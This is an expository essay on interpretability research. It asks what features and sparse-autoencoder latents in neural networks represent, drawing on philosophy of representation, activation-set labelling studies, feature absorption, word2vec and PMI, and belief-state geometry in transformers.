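# What learned features in neural networks represent, and whether they correspond to situations in the world

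## What a feature is and what it would be for one to represent something

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants come from training rather than from a programmer. Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Much of its recent work concerns *features*, which are units inside a network to which researchers attach a meaning and a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "horse" or "true statement". Naming a unit in this way makes a claim about what it represents. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what would make such a claim true of a brain state, and the same question arises for networks. A unit named "horse" might stand for horses, for pictures with a certain outline, or for the word "horse" and the words that tend to surround it. Whether the unit can be wrong about the presence of a horse depends on which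 of these it stands for.

### Activations, directions and latents

A language model first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (about four thousand of them in a small current model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them on. One, the attention update, brings in information from other positions in the text; the other comes from a small network that works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, accordingly write the vector at layer ℓ as a running total:

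h_ℓ = h_0 + (all updates from layers 1 to ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, and the numbers in h_ℓ are the network's *activations* at layer ℓ. An image classifier starts from pixel values instead of tokens, but it also produces a vector of activations at every layer.

Some single units, or neurons, have one meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to directions. A direction is a fixed vector φ with as many entries as h. One finds how much of the direction h contains by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If h = (3, 1) and φ = (0.6, 0.8), the result is 2.6. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network's activations are roughly a weighted sum of meaningful directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight α is the strength of one feature on the given input. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as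 a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

A space of four thousand dimensions can have at most four thousand directions at right angles to one another. Many researchers suspect that networks represent far more features than that by using directions that overlap. A reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this effect interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Because of it, the reading along a "horse" direction can be somewhat above zero even when nothing in the input is horse-like.

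Nobody hands the researcher a list of the directions. The commonest tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations out of a few ingredients at a time. Apart from the choice of letters, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives its two steps as

z = σ(Eh + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c  (decoder)

The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, and the function σ keeps every entry at zero or above. The decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. In the basic version, training reduces the sum of the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and a penalty on the total size of the entries of z, so that only a few entries are nonzero on any one input. Each entry of z is called a *latent*. Its row in E determines when it is active, and its column in D is the direction it adds to ĥ. Training does not assign latents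 meanings such as "horse". Researchers name them afterwards, usually by having another language model write a description based on a sample of the texts on which the latent is active.

With a *probe*, the researcher instead starts with a named property, collects inputs with and without it, and trains a small classifier to detect the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher sets a feature to a chosen value, lets the rest of the network run, and observes what changes. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did this with a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model. The unaltered model continued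 the prompt "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when they turned the latent up, it continued with coffee.

### One word for several things

The post *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*, by Lewis Smith of DeepMind, distinguishes three meanings of "feature". It can mean an attribute of the input, such as a text's being in English. It can mean the pattern of activity with which a network represents that attribute, such as a direction in layer 32. It can also mean an element of a tool for finding such patterns, such as latent number 3242 of a sparse autoencoder. Smith objects that using one word for all three makes them look as if they must coincide. Whether a network has any localised representation of numbers, what form that representation takes, and whether some latent captures it well are separate questions. A network could have such a representation even if no latent captures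 it well. Smith proposed keeping "feature" for the attribute and the network's representation of it, and calling the autoencoder's unit a "latent".

His team had already begun to write this way in *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on its public collection of autoencoders, and his post later gave the argument for it. The field as a whole has not adopted this usage. Ronge and colleagues use "feature" for the autoencoder's unit. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input data, which a "feature vector" encodes. Barez and colleagues use it for any representation inside the model that corresponds to a concept people can understand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that neurons, directions and parts of circuits are also called features, and attributes the varied usage to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse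 a network.

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams distinguishes a representation's *vehicle*, the part of the network that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams shows that two founding papers of the field use "feature" for both. In their 2020 paper on circuits in image networks, Olah and colleagues write that "Early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which puts features inside the network. But they also describe neurons for "recognizing dog related features", which puts features in the picture or the dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for content. In their ideal classifier, each neuron would respond to one "specific visual feature, such as the color red".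 Yet they also call curve detectors a feature, and a detector is something in the network.

Here, a *feature* is a unit found inside a trained network, usually a direction in its activations, to which someone attributes a meaning. It is a vehicle, or a candidate for one, and the property it stands for is its content. A charitable reader can usually tell whether a writer means the vehicle or the content, but confusing them does harm when someone asks about content and gets an answer about vehicles. For example, finding a very clean direction in layer 12 does not answer whether the network represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. A latent is a unit of an autoencoder and may or may not match a feature of the network.

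### A horse, a cow at night and a coffin

A stock example in philosophy is a person who looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, by John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, applies this example to neural networks. Suppose a network that cleans up noisy pictures has a direction that is active on pictures of horses. When the network is given a dim picture of a cow, the "horse" direction becomes active, and the network cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. This case is imaginary, but an ordinary classifier makes the same sort of error when it labels a raccoon as a cat.

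The direction could represent several things. If it represents images of a certain kind, such as those with a large four-legged outline and a long head, the network has made no mistake, because the dim picture has that outline. If it represents horses, the network is wrong, because no horse is there. If it represents "horses, or cows at night", the network is right, because the animal is a cow at night. The same inputs activate the direction in each case, so a list of them cannot show which interpretation is correct. The third interpretation raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which is that if a feature's content is whatever activates it, each error becomes part of the content. Wentworth adds a practical worry that a researcher who finds a direction active on horses and some cows will probably classify it as a feature with mixed meanings, when it may be a horse feature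 in a network that sometimes errs.

Ronge and colleagues found a similar, real case in text. A latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B had been automatically labeled "references to coffee", but it was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin" because it responds to the token "coff". It could represent the letters "coff", coffee, or coffee and coffins, and here an intervention helps to choose between them. The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", which the unaltered model continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the latent, the model wrote "casket" instead. The model still mentioned the same object but used a different word for it, which is what one would expect if the latent has to do with a string of letters, and is hard to reconcile with a content that includes coffins. The prompt did not contain "coff", so the latent's direction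 evidently bears on the word about to be written as well as on words already there.

Their layer-18 coffee latent, by contrast, was active on a passage about a café in English and on the same passage in German and Japanese. The three versions have little or no spelling in common, so the latent can't represent a single string. (It did miss some related words, including "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema".) But it could represent either coffee or mentions of coffee, an ambiguity that is sharper in text than in pictures. A sentence denying that there is any coffee in the house mentions coffee as much as one affirming it. If the latent represents "mentions of coffee", as its label has it, then its activity on the denial is correct whether or not there is any coffee in the house.

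A mismatch between a feature's name and its behaviour has several possible explanations, and the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. Ronge and colleagues discuss some of them for another latent, whose label refers to hazards and influential experiences but which was also active on "exposure" in the photographic sense. The latent may combine several human concepts, or the automatic description may be bad. In the case of the cows at night, there is also the possibility that the description is right and the network is wrong.

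### Covarying with the world, and being right or wrong about it

A state of affairs is a way things are or could be, such as a horse being in the field. When people say that a feature "tracks" or "corresponds to" a state of affairs, they may mean either of two relations.

The weaker one is covariation. A feature covaries with horses if it is more likely, or less likely, to be active when a horse is present than when none is. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which compares how several disciplines talk about representation, describes a permissive usage in which any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is common in machine learning and harmless for many purposes, but it does not explain what makes a representation wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in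 prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, because the reversed signal is still reliable, so the amount of information does not show that the reach is a mistake. Similarly, suppose the horse feature is active on 90 of every 100 photographs with a horse and 3 of every 100 without. Covariation gives no grounds for calling those 3 activations errors, since they are just part of the statistics. A feature active on exactly the photographs *without* horses would covary with horses even more strongly.

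A feature can also covary with several things at once, so covariation doesn't determine which of them it represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their activity covaries with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and elements of texture. On the permissive usage, which counts covariation as representation, the cells represent all three.

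The stronger relation adds a standard of correctness. A feature is *tied to a state of affairs* in this sense if its activity on a given occasion is correct when the state of affairs obtains and a misrepresentation when it does not, while its content stays the same in both cases. Either relation can hold without the other. Heart rate covaries with excitement but never misrepresents it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" no longer covaries with the fuel level, but it still misrepresents that level whenever the tank isn't full.

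The gauge's standard of correctness comes from the people who made it to show the fuel level. It is much less clear where a feature's standard would come from. Petersen argues that when a classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, we ordinarily call this an error because *we* want cats sorted from other animals. He compares a language model that outputs "the earth is flat" to a false Wikipedia entry, which misrepresents only by way of the people who read it. The model may be doing very well at predicting the next token, the task it was trained on. For a feature to be wrong in its own right, the standard has to come from something about the network rather than from the researcher's label. One proposal is that it comes from what training selected the feature to do.

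### What an account of content has to do

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside a language model are ever about anything beyond patterns in language. They treat this as separate from whether the model understands anything or is conscious, since a state can have content without either. They argue that any theory of content that fits artificial networks should do four jobs, because those jobs are what make it useful to talk about representation at all.

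A theory of representation should distinguish what a feature represents from what it merely correlates with. The horse feature surely correlates with grass, fences and saddles, and a theory on which it represents all of these doesn't explain why "horse" is a good name for it.

An account of what a feature represents should explain how error is possible, so it must allow for cases where the feature is active and its content is still *horse*, but no horse is there.

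An account of representation should say which internal states do the representing (the "vehicles"). These can be hard to identify. Barez and colleagues warn that even when researchers find a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere and in other forms. The choice of vehicle also affects whether the network counts as making an error. An autoencoder's latents approximate the network's activations, so a "horse" latent that is active on a cow may reflect a poor fit by the autoencoder, while the network represents the cow correctly.

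Finally, a claim about what a latent represents should help predict what happens under intervention. If a latent's content is the string "coff", suppressing it should remove "coffin" and spare "casket", as it did. A reader who replied to Wentworth and Petersen would also use predictions to decide what counts as an error. On this view, taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads to confident wrong predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the prediction instead gives equal odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches, the right description was "horse or cow at night" all along.

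Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of such systems may match no human concept, since the systems learned under conditions very unlike ours. A theory could do all four jobs and still imply that the "horse" feature stands for something we have no word for.

Two definitions now in use among interpretability researchers specify a vehicle and require more than correlation by bringing in interventions. Ronge and colleagues borrow theirs from Freiesleben: a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues similarly require that a feature's activity predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. But the horse feature can satisfy either definition equally well for *horse* and for *horse or cow at night*. Neither definition determines which of the two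 the feature represents, and therefore whether its response to the dim picture is a mistake.

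## Reading a feature's content from the inputs that activate it

Researchers label most features by running a large body of text through the network, picking out the passages on which each feature is most strongly active, and writing down what those passages have in common. This method rests on the view that a feature represents whatever the inputs in its *activation set* share. The activation set is all the inputs on which the feature is active above a stated threshold.

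### Writing a label and scoring it

In 2024, the research group EleutherAI released software for labelling millions of latents. For each latent, the software collects passages that activate it, marks the tokens where it is active, and asks a language model what the marked tokens have in common. If the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", a reasonable label is "idioms". EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

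A good label should let someone predict where the latent will be active, and researchers usually test this by giving the label to another language model. In *simulation* scoring, the model guesses the latent's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. In *detection* scoring, the model judges only which whole passages activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, the model sees passages with some tokens marked correctly and others marked at random, and judges which marks are right. In *generation* scoring, the model writes new passages to fit the label, and researchers count how many activate the latent. EleutherAI found that for a significant fraction of labels, the new passages did not activate the latent.

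Suppose a latent labelled "medical advice" is active on 1,000 of a million tokens, and 900 of those 1,000 are medical advice. The million tokens include 3,000 tokens of medical advice. As a detector of medical advice, the latent has a precision of 900/1,000 = 0.9 and a recall of 900/3,000 = 0.3. Someone who reads only the activating examples can estimate the precision but not the recall. Checking random inactive tokens hardly helps, because only 2,100 of the 999,000 are medical advice, and a random sample of twenty would include at least one of them about 4% of the time. EleutherAI treats the label as a predictor of the latent, so 0.3 becomes the label's precision and 0.9 its recall, but it also warns that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of that precision.

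The activation set also depends on choices that the researcher makes. Write f(x) for the strength of the feature on an input x, where x is a token together with its context. Then the set is

A(t, D) = {x in D : f(x) > t}

where D is the collection of inputs and t the threshold. Raise t until only the 100 strongest tokens remain, and perhaps all 100 will be medical advice, so that precision rises to 1 while recall falls to 0.03. Change D, and the members of the set change too. Anyone who says that content *is* the activation set therefore owes an account of which t and which D count.

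### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, including one whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Templeton and colleagues checked the label by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it fitted the passages behind roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations. The passages with strong activations all fitted closely. Those with weak activations were less specific and included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The paper offers several explanations. Strength might track the model's confidence that the bridge is the topic, or how close the topic is to the bridge. The autoencoder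 might also have separated neighbouring features badly, overlapping directions might have added a false reading, or the label might be slightly off. The explanation affects how to interpret the feature's content, because a weak activation on a passage about Alcatraz is a mild mistake if strength tracks confidence but accurate if it tracks closeness.

The researchers also tested the latent on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In every language, it had a higher average activation than any other latent. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. No string of letters is common to all these inputs. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate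 Bridge. This result is independent of the activation set, because they intervened on prompts where the latent was inactive.

Templeton and colleagues chose this latent because its meaning looked straightforward, and they do not present it as typical. Their ratings measure only something like the 0.9 in the example above. They report having more trouble quantifying how reliably a latent is active on text that fits its label, and they used the check with the Wikipedia sentences as a stopgap.

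### One neuron, three themes

The content read from a feature's top inputs can depend heavily on the choice of D. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a 2018 language model that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They then looked at the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 of the final layer, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering set began with a date and then described a historical event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have differed from list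 to list.

The researchers then annotated such lists without knowing whether the ten sentences were those that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction, or a random selection. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for neurons and 27 of 33 lists for random directions, but in only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. A neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

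The result for random directions is the most damaging, because there is no reason to think that a random direction represents anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result to the geometry of BERT's vector space, where similar sentences have nearby vectors and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and share a theme. In another collection, the furthest sentences lie in a different part of the space and share a different theme. We should therefore expect a common theme in the top ten even if the direction represents nothing.

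One remedy is a more varied D. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its strongest examples from the Pile, a corpus made up of many smaller ones, and reports that each set of examples came from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. Another remedy is to examine weaker activations too. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reports scores on randomly chosen fragments, to test whether a label based on the top examples explains the whole range of activation. EleutherAI later found, on GPT-2, that labels written from the top examples alone were too narrow, and that labels written from examples at all activation strengths predicted the weaker activations better.

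### Inputs that fit the label but do not activate the latent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied missing activations using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" latent. It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1; the medical latent above would get 0.45.) But it was inactive on the word "short". Latent 1085 was active there instead, and its activating examples were all variants of "short".

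The model still had the information that "short" begins with S. Latent 1085's direction had a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed about the same amount. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the S component from latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. They call this *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent absorbs a general one.

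Absorption results from the penalty that keeps the number of active latents low. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. Suppose the network's directions for these two properties are at right angles, each with length 1. Two latents, one per direction, add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent that covers both adds only √2 ≈ 1.41 and rebuilds the activations equally well. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction and an S latent that is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside a more general one, the general latent became inactive on exactly those cases. They also tested hundreds of language-model autoencoders and found absorption in every one.

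If a feature's content is the set of inputs that activate it, latent 6510 represents "starts with S, but isn't *short*", plus any other exceptions nobody has noticed. A defender of this view can reply that the latent isn't what carries the representation, and that the network's own "starts with S" direction, which a probe can read, has a cleaner activation set. That seems right in this case, but it also means that the activation sets researchers usually inspect, those of latents, can be a poor guide to what the network represents.

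Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such gaps are without relying on a label. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. A latent's *sensitivity* is the fraction of new snippets that activate it. In an autoencoder with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. To check whether the new snippets were poor imitations, human judges who did not know where a snippet came from rated 62 that had failed to activate their latent. They called 79% of these indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave 83% of genuine examples the same rating.

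About 6% of the well-labelled latents failed on at least half of the test snippets. The true share may well be higher, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79% of latents at the largest autoencoder size. Average sensitivity also fell with size, from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

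The size of the autoencoder also affects which activation sets there are to inspect. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. For the same network, a small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because it can then represent "blue square" with one active latent instead of two. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and found that many of the first one's latents break down into parts. One for Einstein was a mixture of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that the choice of size is subjective,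 and that simply making autoencoders larger is unlikely to reveal one correct list of units.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute the more pessimistic reading of such results. Their theory predicts that, if a fixed set of basic features exists, larger autoencoders will recover more of them, starting with the most common, and a general feature lost to splitting should return once the autoencoder is large enough. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,000 latents. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. Some general features did disappear at middle sizes and return at larger ones. These results make it less likely that activation sets are mere artefacts of the autoencoder, though a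 sizeable minority of features depended on its size and many on its training data.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Labels can also score highly even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the open Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their parameters replaced by random numbers. They drew 100 latents from each autoencoder, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word never had the same vector twice, and scores fell almost to chance.

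Even a random network starts from the same vector each time a given token occurs, and its layers may largely preserve the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can then find a latent for a single token, which is easy to label. In one random copy, a latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic label was about people or bodies with authority over something, a theme that evidently came from the labelling model rather than the network.

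Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some latents with a wide spread also had accurate labels. In the random copies, activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens, and latents with a wider spread tended to have worse labels. An average label score hides this difference, and Heap and colleagues do not conclude that latents in trained networks are as empty as those in the random copies. The difference also challenges the view that a latent's content is its activation set, since the "Stark" latent has a good activation set even though the random network never learned to use it.

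### Two properties with one activation set

Even complete data about which inputs activate a feature would not be enough to determine what it represents, because two properties can be *coextensive*, meaning that exactly the same things have both. A common example in philosophy is having a heart and having kidneys, assuming that every animal with one has the other. A feature active on all and only the animals with hearts would then also be active on all and only those with kidneys, so its activations could not show which of the two properties it represents.

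The problem has a direct counterpart in the mathematics of autoencoders. Peng and colleagues point out that if two features always occur together in a body of text, they can't be told apart using that text alone. They imagine someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would be enough until that person needed to describe a tree on its own. Their theorem therefore assumes that each feature sometimes occurs without the other, or at least that the more general of the two does.

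When two properties coincide in the dataset, a researcher can test which one a latent represents by constructing an input that has only one of them. Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent that was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code. It might have represented typing errors, Python errors, or errors in code generally. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on typing errors in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. Nor was it limited to typos in code, because it was active on division by zero, which involves no misspelling.

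Activation strength can also narrow the candidates for what a feature represents. If the bridge latent represented San Francisco landmarks in general, we would expect it to be about as active on Alcatraz as on the bridge, but it is much weaker there. This inference depends on what activation strength means, and several accounts of that fit the latent's weak activations. Strength also can't distinguish between two properties that apply to the same inputs and rise and fall together.

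These replies work when a researcher can think of and build an input that fits one candidate content but not another. Sometimes no such input exists. A flat figure with straight edges has three sides exactly when it has three angles, so no picture could show whether an image network's feature represents the sides or the angles. More often, researchers can build the input but it is unclear how to interpret the result, as with the "horse" feature and the dim picture of a cow. If a feature's content is the set of inputs that activate it, that picture belongs to the set, and the activation cannot be a mistake.

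For some latents, the inputs do not even suggest a candidate interpretation. EleutherAI describes one in a Pythia model that was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. The labelling model could not interpret the examples until it also received the words that the latent made more likely to come next: "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun.

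## Features as groups of contexts that predict the same continuations

The contexts that activate the Pythia latent may have in common the text that tends to follow them, and the same may be true of features in general. This is a version of the *distributional account*, the view that meaning lies in patterns of occurrence in text.

### From word counts to word vectors

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) traces this account to two linguists, Zellig Harris in 1954 and J. R. Firth in 1957. Harris hypothesized that words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. For example, "coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup", "drink" and "hot", which on this view is why their meanings are close.

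To make the idea exact, one needs a measure of how strongly a word w goes with a neighbouring word c. A common choice is *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

Suppose a body of text contains a million pairs of neighbouring words. "Coffee" is the word in 1,000 of them, "cup" is the neighbour in 2,000, and 200 pairs have both. Then P(w, c) is 0.0002, while P(w) P(c) is 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002. The two words occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log 100, or about 4.6. If "the" is the neighbour in 50,000 pairs, about 50 of those would have "coffee" by chance, and if exactly 50 do, the PMI is log 1 = 0. A list of PMI values for every possible neighbour describes how "coffee" is distributed, and the list for "tea" will be similar.

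Word2vec, a popular program for learning word vectors, never computes these values. It gives each word a vector w and each neighbour a vector c, and adjusts them so that the product w·c is high for pairs that occur in the text and low for random pairs. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure aims at. Write x for w·c, n for the number of times a pair occurs, m for the number that chance predicts, and k for the number of random pairs the program draws per real one. For each pair, training tries to maximise

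n log σ(x) + k m log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives eˣ = n/(km). Since n/m is the ratio inside the PMI,

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

For "coffee" and "cup" with k = 5, this is log(200/10) = log 20, or about 3.0. The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every product to take its best value independently of the others. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and k = 5, vectors of 500 numbers missed the best possible value of the objective by 36%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers missed it by 7%.

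These vectors come only from counts of neighbouring words, yet they capture much of what we would call meaning. Counts can also explain finer structure. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network only on which words appear in the same passage, and it arranged the months in a circle, as language models do.

But word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place that holds money. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes a new vector for each occurrence from the text before it. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, whom Arai and Tsugawa quote, regards this as the same approach, because the context that modifies the vector is itself represented in distributional terms. If so, an account of features needs a criterion for when two whole contexts,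 rather than two words, have the same distribution.

### Causal states

*Computational mechanics*, a theory of structure in sequences that grew out of physics, has an exact answer. Two contexts x and y are equivalent if

P(z | x) = P(z | y) for every continuation z

Here z can be any length, so the contexts must agree about everything that might follow, not only the next token. Each group of contexts is called a *causal state*, a slightly misleading name, since the definition uses only probabilities. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves, under some restrictions, that the causal states are the smallest set of states that allows the best possible prediction, and that no other set of that size predicts as well. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) puts the principle informally, saying that a predictor should draw no distinctions that don't help it predict.

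Take a process that prints 0s and 1s. After a 1 it always prints 0, and after a 0 it prints either symbol with probability one half. The probabilities of the next two symbols are

| Last symbol | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The entry for the continuation 10 after a 0 is ½ because the process prints 1 half the time and must then print 0. Longer continuations work the same way, and only the last symbol of the context affects the probabilities. There are 144 possible contexts of ten symbols, since two 1s can't be adjacent, and all of them fall into two causal states, A (the last symbol was 0) and B (the last symbol was 1).

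Someone who has seen no symbols is in a third state, distinct from the other two. In the long run the process is in A two thirds of the time, so the best guess for the first symbol is 0 with probability ⅔. The third state never recurs after the first symbol, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such states transient.

If a network trained on this process has a feature that is active in state B, we could describe its content as "the last symbol was 1" or as "the next symbol must be 0". Both descriptions apply to the same contexts, so grouping contexts by their continuations gives no reason to prefer either. But if we define the groups by the probabilities of the process, the feature is in error when it is active after a 0, because that context does not belong to state B. If we define them by the network's own predictions instead, the context belongs to whichever group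 the network assigns it, so the activation no longer counts as an error and the disjunction problem returns.

### Belief states in trained transformers

One symbol is enough to reveal which state the two-state process is in. In most processes the observer has to stay uncertain, and the best predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is a *belief state*, though the term implies nothing about belief in the ordinary sense. Write η for the list and T⁽ˣ⁾ for the table of chances of printing x while moving from one hidden state to another. On seeing x, the predictor updates by Bayes' rule:

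η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

For the two-state process, η starts at (⅔, ⅓). If the first symbol is 1, the process must have been in A, because only A can print 1. It does so with probability ½, and the process then moves to B. The new weights are (0, ⅔ × ½) = (0, ⅓), and dividing by their sum gives (0, 1), so the process is now certain to be in B.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside small transformers. They trained one transformer to predict the next token in sequences generated by Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal. The researchers recorded the transformer's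 final activations (64 numbers per input) on all possible inputs and calculated the correct belief for each input. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of the activations that best matched these beliefs. The projection reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from just any activations.

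A linear probe can't show whether a network trained on Mess3 represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities, because the two are linearly equivalent in this process, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. The second process used by Shai and colleagues can separate them. It repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. An observer who joins midway can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit and differ only about later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to find this match, because no single layer contained the whole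 geometry. Keeping these distinctions helps even a network trained only to predict the next token, because a difference that doesn't affect the current prediction may affect the one two tokens later.

The transformer's beliefs need not be about the particular hidden machine that generated the text, because infinitely many machines can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, and the network is trained only on the sequences. Shai and colleagues therefore expect a network to represent beliefs about a minimal machine, which the statistics of the text determine. They found no circuit that updates the beliefs, did not intervene on the representations, and worked with machines that had at most five hidden states.

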